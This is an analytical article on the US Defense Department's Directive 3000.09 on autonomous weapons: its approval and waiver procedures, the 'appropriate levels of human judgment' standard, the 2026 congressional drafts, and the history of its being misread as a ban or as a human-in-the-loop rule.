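Once the Army has developed and tested the munition, it needs a second approval. For this approval, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary, while the other two reviewers stay the same. Under the 2012 directive, the same three officials gave both approvals: the policy under secretary, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Most of the change came from the department splitting the acquisition post in two in 2018. The 2023 text also moved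 the military's role in the review from the chairman to the vice chairman.

The criteria cover mostly the same topics as before, but the reviewers now look at results instead of plans. The Army must have shown that the munition, its controls and its training allow people to exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. The protections against failure and interference must be in place, and a full legal review must be complete. The 2023 text also requires a way to monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data and use that could cause failures. The Army must also prove that it can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

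Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. Fielding a prototype counts, so the Army would need the second approval before sending even ten experimental munitions to a war, whether or not it called the deployment a trial.

An approval does not cover later versions that differ substantially in their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. If the Army later wanted the munition to hunt missile launchers as well, it would probably have to get both approvals again. The same applies when a service turns an existing weapon into an autonomous one, unless the new use is exempt. Human Rights Watch concedes that these rules could address an older criticism that armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

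### Changing one fact about the munition

The exemptions depend on how the department intends to use a weapon, so a similar munition could be exempt. Suppose the Navy adapts one to protect a crewed destroyer. It circles near the ship, picks out incoming drones and rams them, while a sailor watches on a screen and can call it off. It is still autonomous, because it selects its own targets. But it would not need either senior approval, as long as it attacks only equipment and the Navy uses it against attacks that are too fast or too heavy for the crew to handle one by one.

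This exemption would not cover sending the munition inland to destroy the radars that help the enemy aim at the ship. Doing that might also protect the ship, but it would not be intercepting an attack.

For example, the directive does not require senior review for the Phalanx gun, which the Navy has used since 1980. Horowitz writes that an operator normally controls it directly but can switch on an automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a human can track. Ships in the Red Sea have used the Phalanx against Houthi missiles.

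Now suppose the Army keeps its original mission but has an operator approve each target. The munition finds a radar vehicle, sends the operator a picture, and attacks only if the operator agrees. This makes it semi-autonomous, so it is exempt from senior review even though the hardware and the target haven't changed. It could also finish an approved attack after losing its radio link. Tan describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, as able to pursue a selected target without a connection.

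The Army would lose the exemption if it added a mode for attacking unapproved radars when the enemy jams the link, even if operators expected to approve nearly every target.

### Waivers

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews, or the vice chairman, may request a waiver. The 2012 text let the policy under secretary, the acquisition under secretary "and" the chairman request one, which could have meant they had to do so together. The 2023 text uses "or" instead. It does not define an urgent military need or set a maximum length for a waiver.

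A waiver cannot remove the legal review. The Department of Defense's 2012 text stated this explicitly. The 2023 text does not, but it seems to have the same effect. It lets the deputy secretary waive only the section on senior review and the policy paragraph that requires the two approvals. The services' duty to carry out legal reviews and the testing rules are elsewhere in the directive. However, a waiver can now remove the senior officials' check that the legal review is complete.

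If a war began while the munition was waiting for its second approval, the vice chairman could request a waiver and the deputy secretary could grant it that day. The Army would still have to complete the testing and legal review, at least on paper, but the three senior officials would no longer have to verify that it had. A service that urgently needs a weapon is probably not the best judge of whether its own tests were good enough.

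Congress now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days of issuing it. The requirement is in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which is included in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The requirement also covers waivers under any directive that replaces 3000.09. It does not give the committees a veto, and troops might already have used the weapon by the time the notice arrives.

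### The difference between a ban and a permission procedure

The directive is a permission procedure. It stops a weapon only until the right officials approve it, and it gives designers criteria they can try to meet, whereas a ban on a type of weapon would apply however well the weapon performed. The directive's flow chart contains the words "Do not develop or field the system", but only for a weapon that has been through the review without winning approval. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

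Human Rights Watch, a critic of the directive, agrees that it does not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon. The group proposes two prohibitions, one on weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and another on autonomous weapons that target people.

Human Rights Watch would forbid a version of the munition that hunted individual soldiers, even if it had a perfect test record. The directive would allow it if it passed testing and legal review, and if senior officials approved it or the deputy secretary waived their review. In practice, it would have more trouble meeting these requirements than the radar-hunting munition. Horowitz thinks it is easier to imagine showing that an autonomous weapon works against ships or planes than against individual people, and that showing this would be harder still if the weapon had to judge whether someone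 was a combatant.

Some arms control experts think the revised procedure helps weapon developers. The reissue grew from 15 pages to 24, partly because it added the ethical principles for AI. Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, argued in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023) that although the new text looks stricter at first, its clearer requirements and better-organised reviews give developers a road map to approval. He thought designers could now work through the requirements one by one and expect to succeed. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint".

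### Whether the review has worked as a ban in practice

An approval process can have the same effect as a ban if officials never grant approval or if the process deters people from applying. The best public evidence on this is from March 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review."

Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations: either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to trigger the review, or any that were had received waivers. From our reading of the directive, the first seems more likely, because the exemptions cover most of the autonomous defences the military already had, and the most advanced new programmes were still experimental.

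 There is no public evidence of a waiver from those years.

A third possibility is that people were avoiding the review. Horowitz writes that many people in the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, and an officer who believed this had little reason to propose one. A programme could also avoid the review by having a person approve each target.

Whichever explanation is right, if no weapon had to go through the review before March 2019, the reviewers cannot have refused one. For more than six years, the procedure could have worked as a ban only by discouraging people. Horowitz thinks it did discourage them, and that misunderstandings of the policy created "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to greater autonomy. He was in a good position to know, but he does not name a weapon that a service dropped or delayed for this reason, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was.

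After the reissue, the department stopped saying whether it had reviewed or approved any autonomous weapons. At a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, an official said there were constant conversations about how weapons fall under the directive, but would not comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop asked the department about reviews and approvals several times that year. By October 2023, the department had only refused to discuss particular weapons, without giving an explicit reason.

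In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", and added that the details were "not unclassified". This probably means that by then at least one weapon had entered the review or was preparing for it, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers approved anything.

Little has become public since then. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons. In July, Tan found no reports that the US military had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct statement from the department that it had not. Tan mentions one project that could eventually produce such a weapon, Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

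Congress may know more than the public, because the defence policy act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Secretary to report to the defence committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The evidence therefore does not show that the review works as a ban. Until 2019 the reviewers had received no requests, and there is no public record of any later decisions. The absence of announced approvals since then could mean that they refused every weapon, approved several in secret or still received no requests.

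### Human Rights Watch's criticism and the reply

Human Rights Watch objects to this secrecy. It argues that outsiders need transparency to trust the policy, monitor it and hold officials accountable, and it wants the department to conduct the reviews openly and limit its use of waivers. It considers the waiver a significant loophole that the department kept from the 2012 version. The group is particularly concerned that an autonomous weapon that targets people needs only senior review, which the department can waive.

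Horowitz defends the review as a simple checklist based on existing rules, and calls its criteria "commonsense requirements that any weapon system should be able to meet". For example, a weapon must pass a legal review of whether troops could use it lawfully, which US policy already requires for every weapon. He also thinks the extra review can increase troops' trust in weapons they might otherwise hesitate to use.

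The text mostly supports him. Many of the criteria refer to other department documents on acquisition, the law of war, system safety and cybersecurity, which apply to weapons in general. Some go a bit further, such as the requirements that the Army prove it can quickly reprogram the munition and that the munition stop or get more input if it cannot finish within its limits. The main addition is that three senior officials must personally verify all this twice.

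The legal and testing duties still apply when the deputy secretary waives the review, which makes the waiver less alarming in one respect. But the waiver removes the senior officials' scrutiny, which may be most of what the review adds.

Horowitz's argument also does not answer the complaint about secrecy. Officials can apply sensible, familiar criteria badly, and outsiders have no way to check. The department has good reasons to keep some details of new weapons from its enemies, but it said in 2019 that no reviews had been required, and it could presumably publish a number now without naming any weapon. Human Rights Watch's deeper objection is that any lawful and reliable autonomous weapon could meet the directive's requirements. Horowitz would agree with that description but considers it a strength of the policy.

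## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central standard calls for weapons designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The standard applies to every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous weapons and the defensive systems that don't need senior review.

The 2023 directive's glossary does not define "appropriate" or "judgment", though it does define "fielding", "operator" and "operating state". The rest of the phrase and some requirements elsewhere in the directive give a rough idea of what the department expects.

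### The wording of the standard

The standard is a design rule that requires weapons to "allow" people to exercise judgment, which is not quite the same as requiring people to exercise it. If a commander carelessly launched a well-designed munition into a crowded area, the weapon would still meet the standard. The commander would violate a separate paragraph, which requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to use "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). For weapons that use AI, the department's ethical principles also require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

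Under the directive, "commanders and operators" exercise this judgment. A commander typically decides whether an attack is justified and which weapon to use, while an operator handles the weapon itself. The directive doesn't specify how they should divide the judgment or require both to judge every attack.

Commanders and operators exercise this judgment over "the use of force", which is broader than the choice of each target. The Congressional Research Service takes this requirement to mean human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It says manual control is not required, although reports often claim that it is.

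"Levels" implies that some weapons need more human judgment than others. The US government explained this in an August 2018 paper on human-machine interaction for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The paper, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the domain and type of warfare, and the operational context, and even between functions of the same weapon. On this view, the radar-hunting munition described earlier might need a person to choose its search area but not to steer it.

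The directive is more concrete about the information people also need to judge well. The military services must certify that operators have trained to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. They must also make sure that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The controls must make clear to operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform.

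Before using the munition, a commander would therefore need to know more than that it "finds radars", such as how often it confuses a weather radar with a military one. An inspector could check whether the training covered this, whereas no one could check compliance with the word "appropriate" alone.

### Why human judgment does not mean a human in the loop

A human can be in the loop and exercise very little judgment. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. Those clicks might follow an hour of careful thought or none. Conversely, an officer who studied the terrain for a day and sent the radar-hunting munition only into empty desert would have exercised a lot of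 judgment without approving any individual shot.

Horowitz writes that the Defense Department intentionally left the phrase "human in the loop" out of the directive. He thinks the phrase confuses two levels of decision. A person always approves the mission and sends forces into the field, which is the operational level, but may or may not approve each individual attack, which is the tactical level. In the operational sense there is a human in the loop even when a weapon picks its own targets, which helps explain why some officials talk as if policy required one. Horowitz suggests dropping the "loop" language for autonomous weapons and talking about human responsibility instead.

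An essay in the magazine Providence makes a similar point with the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot uses the aircraft's radar to find another aircraft, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. The human is in the "loop" if it includes the decision to fire, but not if it covers only the missile's choice of course. The essay also objects that talking about a loop leads planners to start with the machine's task and then look for a place to put the person. It argues that they should first define the person's task and then ask where a machine could help.

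### Meaningful human control and the American objection

Many states and campaigners prefer the standard of "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch argues that "control" is the better word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. For example, an officer who understood what a weapon was about to do but had no way to affect it would have judgment without control.

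The United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz explains that it implies a level of human supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet, "let alone unguided weapons". For example, nobody can steer or recall an ordinary bomb once it has left the aircraft.

This is a good objection to the phrase if "control" means continuous supervision. It is weaker against the ban that Human Rights Watch proposes, which covers only weapons that select targets themselves. The ban would not affect an ordinary bomb, which doesn't select targets. It would be harder to apply to homing missiles, because people disagree about how much of the selecting the missiles do.

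The American objection also affected the wording of the directive. The 2012 text required weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 text dropped those words, along with several other references to control. At the January 2023 briefing for civil society groups, a Pentagon official said the change was "for technical accuracy", because there had been questions about how "control" differed from "judgment".

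The change probably made little practical difference, as the 2023 text still requires protection against hacking and tampering. It also still uses the word "control" to define semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators must keep control over the decision to select targets. The department therefore seems willing to describe some weapons as under human control, but not to require human control of all weapons.

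### Judgment before anyone or anything picks a target

In the American view, people can exercise the necessary judgment well before a weapon picks a target. Horowitz defines appropriate human judgment as "an informed human decision before the use of force", one that ensures accountability and compliance with the law. Designers and testers make some of the relevant decisions when they determine what the weapon will recognise as a target. Commanders make others when they authorise the weapon for a mission, as do operators when they launch it or switch it on.

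Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that in more autonomous systems, developers' decisions increasingly "drive outcomes". But the directive's standard mentions only commanders and operators. A weapon that left them with nothing to decide would not seem to meet that standard, however carefully engineers chose the rules for recognising a target.

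Horowitz works through several cases to show who does the judging.

A commander judges in advance that a ship may use the Navy's Phalanx gun for defence. During an attack, an operator judges that there are too many threats to handle one by one and switches the gun to automatic mode. The gun then selects targets and fires at them. Nobody judges each incoming missile, but the operator made the decision very recently, about threats already heading for the ship.

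Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to recognise targets, fired where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander has already authorised the use of force, and an operator judges that it is time to launch. After launch, the missile turns on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and steers into it, and nobody can override it. Horowitz argues that this is the same kind of human decision as firing an AMRAAM, except that the seeker is more capable.

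That comparison depends on what the pilot knew at launch. In the *Providence* account of the AMRAAM, the pilot has already found a particular aircraft and judged it hostile. If the pilot of the AI missile has done the same, the smarter seeker only helps the missile hit the aircraft the pilot chose. But if the pilot fires into an area where enemy aircraft are likely to be, the missile's software has to determine which aircraft is hostile, a judgment the pilot used to make. Horowitz's description of a missile that will "look for a target" fits either case. Under the directive's definitions, the missile would probably be semi-autonomous in the first case and autonomous in the second.

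In what Horowitz calls "a harder case", the later version of the collaborative combat aircraft would attack enemy bombers without a pilot's oversight. Testers would first have to establish that its software can accurately identify the bombers. A commander would then judge that the war justifies attacking them and that this aircraft is suitable for the mission. The aircraft would determine whether a plane is a bomber and, if so, fire. Horowitz holds the commander accountable for the result. He doesn't mention an operator, so almost all of the judgment about this attack would come from the commander before the aircraft took off.

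In all three cases, a person decides to use force against a certain kind of target, and the machine determines whether a particular object is of that kind (unless the missile's pilot has already chosen the object). The cases differ in how long the person's decision has to remain valid. For Phalanx it may be a minute, but for the uncrewed aircraft it could be hours, during which a ceasefire might begin or an airliner might stray into the area. The directive reduces this problem by requiring weapons to keep to the intended time and area, but a commander still has to set those limits tightly enough.

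Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would need more human involvement to meet the standard, because a tank in ground combat could meet a huge variety of situations and targets. Without major advances in AI, it would probably need a lot of human oversight and a narrow set of missions. His rule of thumb, which is not in the directive, is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, meaning one with fewer things the weapon could mistake for a target. The same flexible standard could therefore require different amounts of oversight for different weapons and battlefields.

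### The exception for nuclear weapons

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. *Providence* describes this as the only mention of a human in the loop in the department's strategy and policy. Horowitz finds the wording awkward but thinks it arguably makes sense, given how destructive nuclear weapons are and how important it is that the decision comes from the highest level.

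The promise covers the launch order and actions critical to "informing" the president, which presumably means that software should not be able to pass on a warning of an incoming attack without a person checking it.

It is less clear how long the promise will last. Horowitz still cited it as the exception in May 2025, four months into President Trump's second term. But a posture review is a policy document, which a later administration can replace without Congress's approval.

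Some members of Congress have tried to put a similar rule into law. The Arms Control Association notes that a bipartisan group sought a ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions in 2023, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 contains one. The draft's ban would be more binding than the 2022 promise but narrower, as it does not seem to cover the information that reaches the president. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed a separate bill that would ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which the committee's draft would not do.

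### Is the standard too open to exclude anything?

Human Rights Watch complains that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who will determine it. *Providence* points out that the directive names the officials who must decide for weapons that need senior review, which partly answers the second complaint. For exempt weapons, the decision is mostly up to the military service that wants them.

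A weapon would presumably fail the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard if nobody could limit where it went, or if its users had no idea what it would attack. But it would also fail the directive's separate requirements on time and area limits, understandable controls and testing. It is difficult to think of a weapon that would meet all of those requirements and still clearly fail the standard.

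Vague standards such as "reasonable" can become more precise as courts apply them and publish their decisions. The Pentagon hasn't published any decisions about which weapons allow appropriate judgment, so outsiders have no examples to learn from. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told *Small Wars Journal* that ambiguity "serves the interest of those deploying these systems".

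Saxon (2016) makes a different criticism in *A human touch*, a chapter in a book on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons. He argues that autonomous technology will keep getting faster and that militaries will feel pressure to use that speed, which he predicts will eventually make the standard "ineffective and irrelevant". If an enemy's weapons react in milliseconds, a force that waits for human decisions may lose, so commanders will have a strong reason to make those decisions earlier and in more general terms.

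Phalanx shows how this could happen. Because people cannot keep up with a large attack, the operator's judgment is now limited to choosing the mode. That seems reasonable for a gun that shoots at incoming missiles, but the same argument could justify automatic modes for many other weapons, and a standard that adjusts to each new context might never be violated. Saxon seems right that speed tends to weaken the standard. His prediction that the standard will eventually become irrelevant is harder to assess, because the department doesn't disclose how its reviewers apply it.

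The main reply to these criticisms is that a fixed rule would fit some weapons badly. If the directive required a person to approve every target, Phalanx would be much less useful in the situation its automatic mode exists for, and sailors might die. A rule loose enough for Phalanx would be far too loose for an autonomous tank in a town. The 2018 paper's argument for flexibility is strong on this point.

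However, it is mostly an argument against a single rule for all weapons. The department could keep the flexible standard and add a few fixed minimums for particular kinds of weapon. The directive already does something similar by treating weapons that attack equipment differently from weapons that attack people, and Human Rights Watch's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would build on the same distinction. The department could also publish worked examples like Horowitz's, which would explain what it considers appropriate without restricting any weapon.

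### How the Senate's 2026 draft would spell out the standard

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more specific in its draft of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2027. The draft keeps the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists features that autonomous weapons and military AI systems would need. According to the Arms Control Association, the systems would have to:

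- allow human operators to supervise them
- include methods for intervening or terminating
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- operate in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy

The directive requires designs that allow people to exercise judgment, whereas the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" it. Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft essentially bans using the technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft would therefore prohibit autonomous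 weapons only when human judgment fell below a level it still calls "appropriate", which is not the general ban that the article's title suggests.

The listed features could matter more than the general language. Phalanx would probably pass easily, because an operator watches it and can take it out of automatic mode. Horowitz's missile might not, because nobody can intervene after launch. The uncrewed aircraft would have trouble passing if jamming cut it off from its controllers. Much would depend on whether a weapon that aborts its own attack counts as having a method of termination, and on whether Congress meant to cover homing missiles that have been in service for decades. If lawmakers applied the list strictly, it would come close to requiring a human on the loop, but it still would not require a person to approve each attack.

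The draft would also create a central repository, which the directive lacks, for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In time, these reports could give officials some of the evidence they need to determine how much human judgment a type of weapon requires. A committee summary quoted in Breaking Defense (2026) describes the provisions as "specifying standards for human judgment", along with testing requirements and prohibited uses.

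Most of the text came from a bill that two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The draft also includes large parts of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Democratic Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June as S. 4682.

*Small Wars Journal* reported that Kelly's provision would effectively override President Trump's order to update the directive, by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. This is partly right, because if the provision became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the standard by revising its own policy. But it would not guarantee that a human takes part in every attack, since the standard does not require that now. Tsotniashvili called the provision "a step forward"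 but warned that without ways to hold people accountable, it might preserve only the appearance of human control.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its directive, but would leave more of the decisions to the department. It would also cover some software that the directive may not. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including systems that recommend targets.

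### What happened to the Senate text

The Senate committee sent its bill to the full Senate on an 18–9 vote. Kelly voted against it even though it included his provision, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the war in Iran. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked the bill from advancing over the administration's handling of the war, as CBS News reported, and not over autonomous weapons.

The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House had also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a bill on voter identification, before sending the package to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes to pass that bill, so the defence act would be hard to pass for a second reason, unrelated to weapons.

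In September the watchdog group POGO described the defence act as "almost done". But on 22 October the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress to add strong safeguards on military AI to it, which suggests that lawmakers had not settled the text. The act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If the final version follows the House version, the Pentagon will keep most of its freedom to decide what "appropriate" means.

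## How the directive came to be read as a ban

People have misread Directive 3000.09 in two main ways, as a ban on autonomous weapons and as a rule that a person must approve each attack. Such a rule would be nearly equivalent to a ban, because the directive defines a weapon whose operator selects every target as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous. Both misreadings appeared within five months of the directive's release.

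### Human Rights Watch's "moratorium"

In November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued the directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. They then studied the directive to see how close it came to the ban they wanted.

In a press release of 16 April 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) called the directive "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons" and stated that it required a human to be "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. The group's briefing paper, *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), was more careful in parts, acknowledging that the directive did not impose the ban the group wanted and calling it "in effect a moratorium" with possible waivers. But the paper also stated that the directive "prohibits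 the use of lethal force by fully autonomous systems" for a limited time. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that the group was about to launch, repeated the moratorium claim in a web post, *New US policy*.

Human Rights Watch read the 2012 directive as a ban based on its list of three permitted uses. Semi-autonomous weapons "may be used" to apply lethal force. Supervised autonomous weapons may be used to defend crewed bases and platforms, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Other autonomous weapons may be used to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Anyone who took the list as complete would conclude that an autonomous weapon could never lawfully kill a person on its own.

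However, the list only determined which approval procedure a weapon went through. According to the sentence introducing it, weapons for the listed uses would follow the department's ordinary procedures. The next paragraph required three senior officials to review weapons for all other uses, and a reader who stopped at the end of the list would have missed that requirement.

Human Rights Watch described the senior review in the next paragraph as a "waiver" of the prohibition. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which separately lets the deputy secretary waive the review for urgent military need. On the group's reading, the deputy secretary would be waiving a waiver. The group noticed this oddity and called it a "loophole within this loophole".

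The group's reading was partly right, because nobody could field a lethal autonomous weapon outside the listed uses until the three officials approved it, and they had approved none. But a service could have submitted a weapon for review in the directive's first week, whereas a moratorium would have stopped everyone for a period. Steve Goose, who directed the group's arms division, conceded in the same press release that the policy "clearly leaves the door open to future acquisition and use" of such weapons.

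### An expiry date that every directive had

The directive looked temporary because its original text required the department to reissue, cancel or recertify it within five years, or it would expire on 21 November 2022. Human Rights Watch read this as a limit on the supposed ban and worried that the department might not renew the directive.

The clause was standard wording. The Department of Defense's *General changes to all standards*, a drafting guide for its policy documents, prescribed the same sentence with a blank for the date. An instruction on managing such documents, which the Department of Defense (2012) put into effect two months before the directive, also had an expiry date, 26 September 2022. That date presumably did not mean that the department planned to stop managing its policy documents for ten years.

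The directive as amended in May 2017 no longer contained the clause. By the time of the reissue, Human Rights Watch (2023) was itself citing the department's general rule that directives must be updated or cancelled within ten years.

Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also points out that all directives had this lifespan. She writes that the misreading led some observers to think the department was stalling before it pursued "killer robots", and that this contributed to the birth of Stop Killer Robots. The last claim seems doubtful, because Human Rights Watch was calling for a ban before the directive existed, and the press release with the word "moratorium" already gave the date of the campaign's launch, a week later. The misreading may have given the campaign a useful precedent, but it probably didn't create the campaign.

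### Two Army officers in 2021

The belief that policy required a human in the loop persisted within the military for years. In early February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's joint office for countering small drones, discussed drone swarms on a teleconference. He said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop", and that existing department policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point" to authorise the engagement. The Pentagon published his remarks in a news story, which ASDNews also carries as *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021).

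Gregory Allen, who led an AI governance project at the think tank CSIS, responded in CSIS's 2022 *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong" because neither the directive nor any other department policy contained such a requirement. Allen found the mistake remarkable because Pelini's office developed counter-drone technology, and the directive expressly exempted some uses of that technology, such as supervised base defence, from senior review.

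Pelini's first remark is partly defensible. The exemption applied only to supervised weapons, so removing the human completely would have required senior approval, which nobody is known to have received. His second remark misdescribes the directive. But the Pentagon's story attributed the requirement to "rules of engagement", which are orders to particular forces and can be stricter than department policy. Some troops may therefore have been under a human-in-the-loop rule that did not come from the directive.

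Two months later, in April 2021, General Mike Murray spoke at a conference on the law of future war. Murray was the four-star head of Army Futures Command, which plans the Army's modernisation. He was open to automatic fire against machines. He asked whether a person could make 100 separate decisions about an incoming drone swarm, and whether a human in the loop was even necessary against an unmanned target. He added that the Army's Patriot missiles and its C-RAM guns, which shoot down rockets and mortar rounds, could already fire automatically.

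Murray said that for lethal force against people, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". He thought this was "well within our current policies". Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021) reported his remarks and added that requiring a human was "official Defense Department policy", a claim Allen rejected.

The news report seems more clearly wrong than General Murray. The directive lets a commander insist on human approval, though it does not require it. Murray may have meant only that, although Allen counts him among the officers who had misunderstood the policy. The reporter took his hedged remark about what policy allowed and presented it as a requirement. The same outlet had reported in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, so it evidently made the mistake despite knowing about the review.

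Murray's line also resembles the clause in the 2012 text that excluded humans as targets. That clause applied only to the exemption for supervised defensive weapons, so an autonomous weapon meant to select people would need senior review. A reader could easily remember the exclusion and forget how narrow it was, though there is no evidence that Murray did.

### Military practice was stricter than the rule

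The Army's own practice gave its officers little reason to doubt that a human had to approve each attack. In its Project Convergence wargames in autumn 2020, AI found potential targets in satellite images and sent the data to artillery batteries in tens of seconds, compared with tens of minutes for the traditional process. But a person still approved each computer-generated order before it went to the guns.

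Murray described a similar division of labour for tanks. In the Cold War, the Army considered a young gunner ready for battle if he could tell friendly from enemy vehicles on flash cards 80 percent of the time. Murray said experimental algorithms could now reach about 98.8 percent, but the algorithm only made a recommendation, and "the trigger pull is up to that kid behind the cannon."

An officer who had seen only arrangements like these could easily assume that a rule required them. But the Army could have tried a different arrangement in its next experiment without changing the directive, since senior review is not required until a weapon is about to enter formal development. There was also no well-known counterexample. According to Allen, by 2022 no part of the department had tried to take a weapon through the review.

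### What the 2023 rewrite corrected

The 2023 text removed the original's most misleading feature by putting the rule on senior review first and then listing the exceptions as weapons for which this review "is not required". Horowitz told reporters that the Department of Defense wanted the list to be clearly a list of exemptions "rather than a list of what you can or can't do", according to Defense One's *When May a Robot Kill?*. The department also replaced the phrase about not selecting humans as targets with "materiel targets", which looks less like a general rule against autonomous weapons killing people.

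Allen had asked for a diagram showing which weapons needed review, and the new directive includes one. He had also asked how the review would handle machine-learning models that developers retrain on new data. If every retraining restarted the process, he warned, an already formidable barrier could become "an insurmountable one". The 2023 text requires a new review only when changes take the weapon outside the scope of its earlier approval. Allen had also asked for a definition of "AI-enabled", but the directive does not give one.

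Outside critics now read the directive more accurately. In its 2023 review, Human Rights Watch no longer described the directive as a moratorium. It complained instead that the directive contains neither of the prohibitions the group wants. The rewrite of the directive and a decade of argument about the policy probably both helped.

But the new text never states that the department permits autonomous weapons, or that a human need not approve each attack. Readers have to infer both from the definitions and exemptions. Horowitz said at the press briefing that the department permits these weapons, but an officer who consults the directive years later may not know that. The department could also have corrected the myth by announcing that a particular autonomous weapon had passed the review, but DefenseScoop found in 2023 that it would not discuss individual weapons.

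Horowitz conceded in May 2025 that the update "did not fully address" the misunderstandings. He wrote that Pentagon officials, people at think tanks and world leaders were still citing a requirement that did not exist. In a US Army War College Press monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that the policy itself should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. He proposes that it define what appropriate human judgment means throughout the engagement process, which would give officials something more exact to cite than the "loop".

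### The official who put the loop in the directive in 2026

In June 2026, after President Trump had ordered another update, an unnamed defence official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that "when using autonomous capabilities", a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that the department "maintains" this in Directive 3000.09 (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

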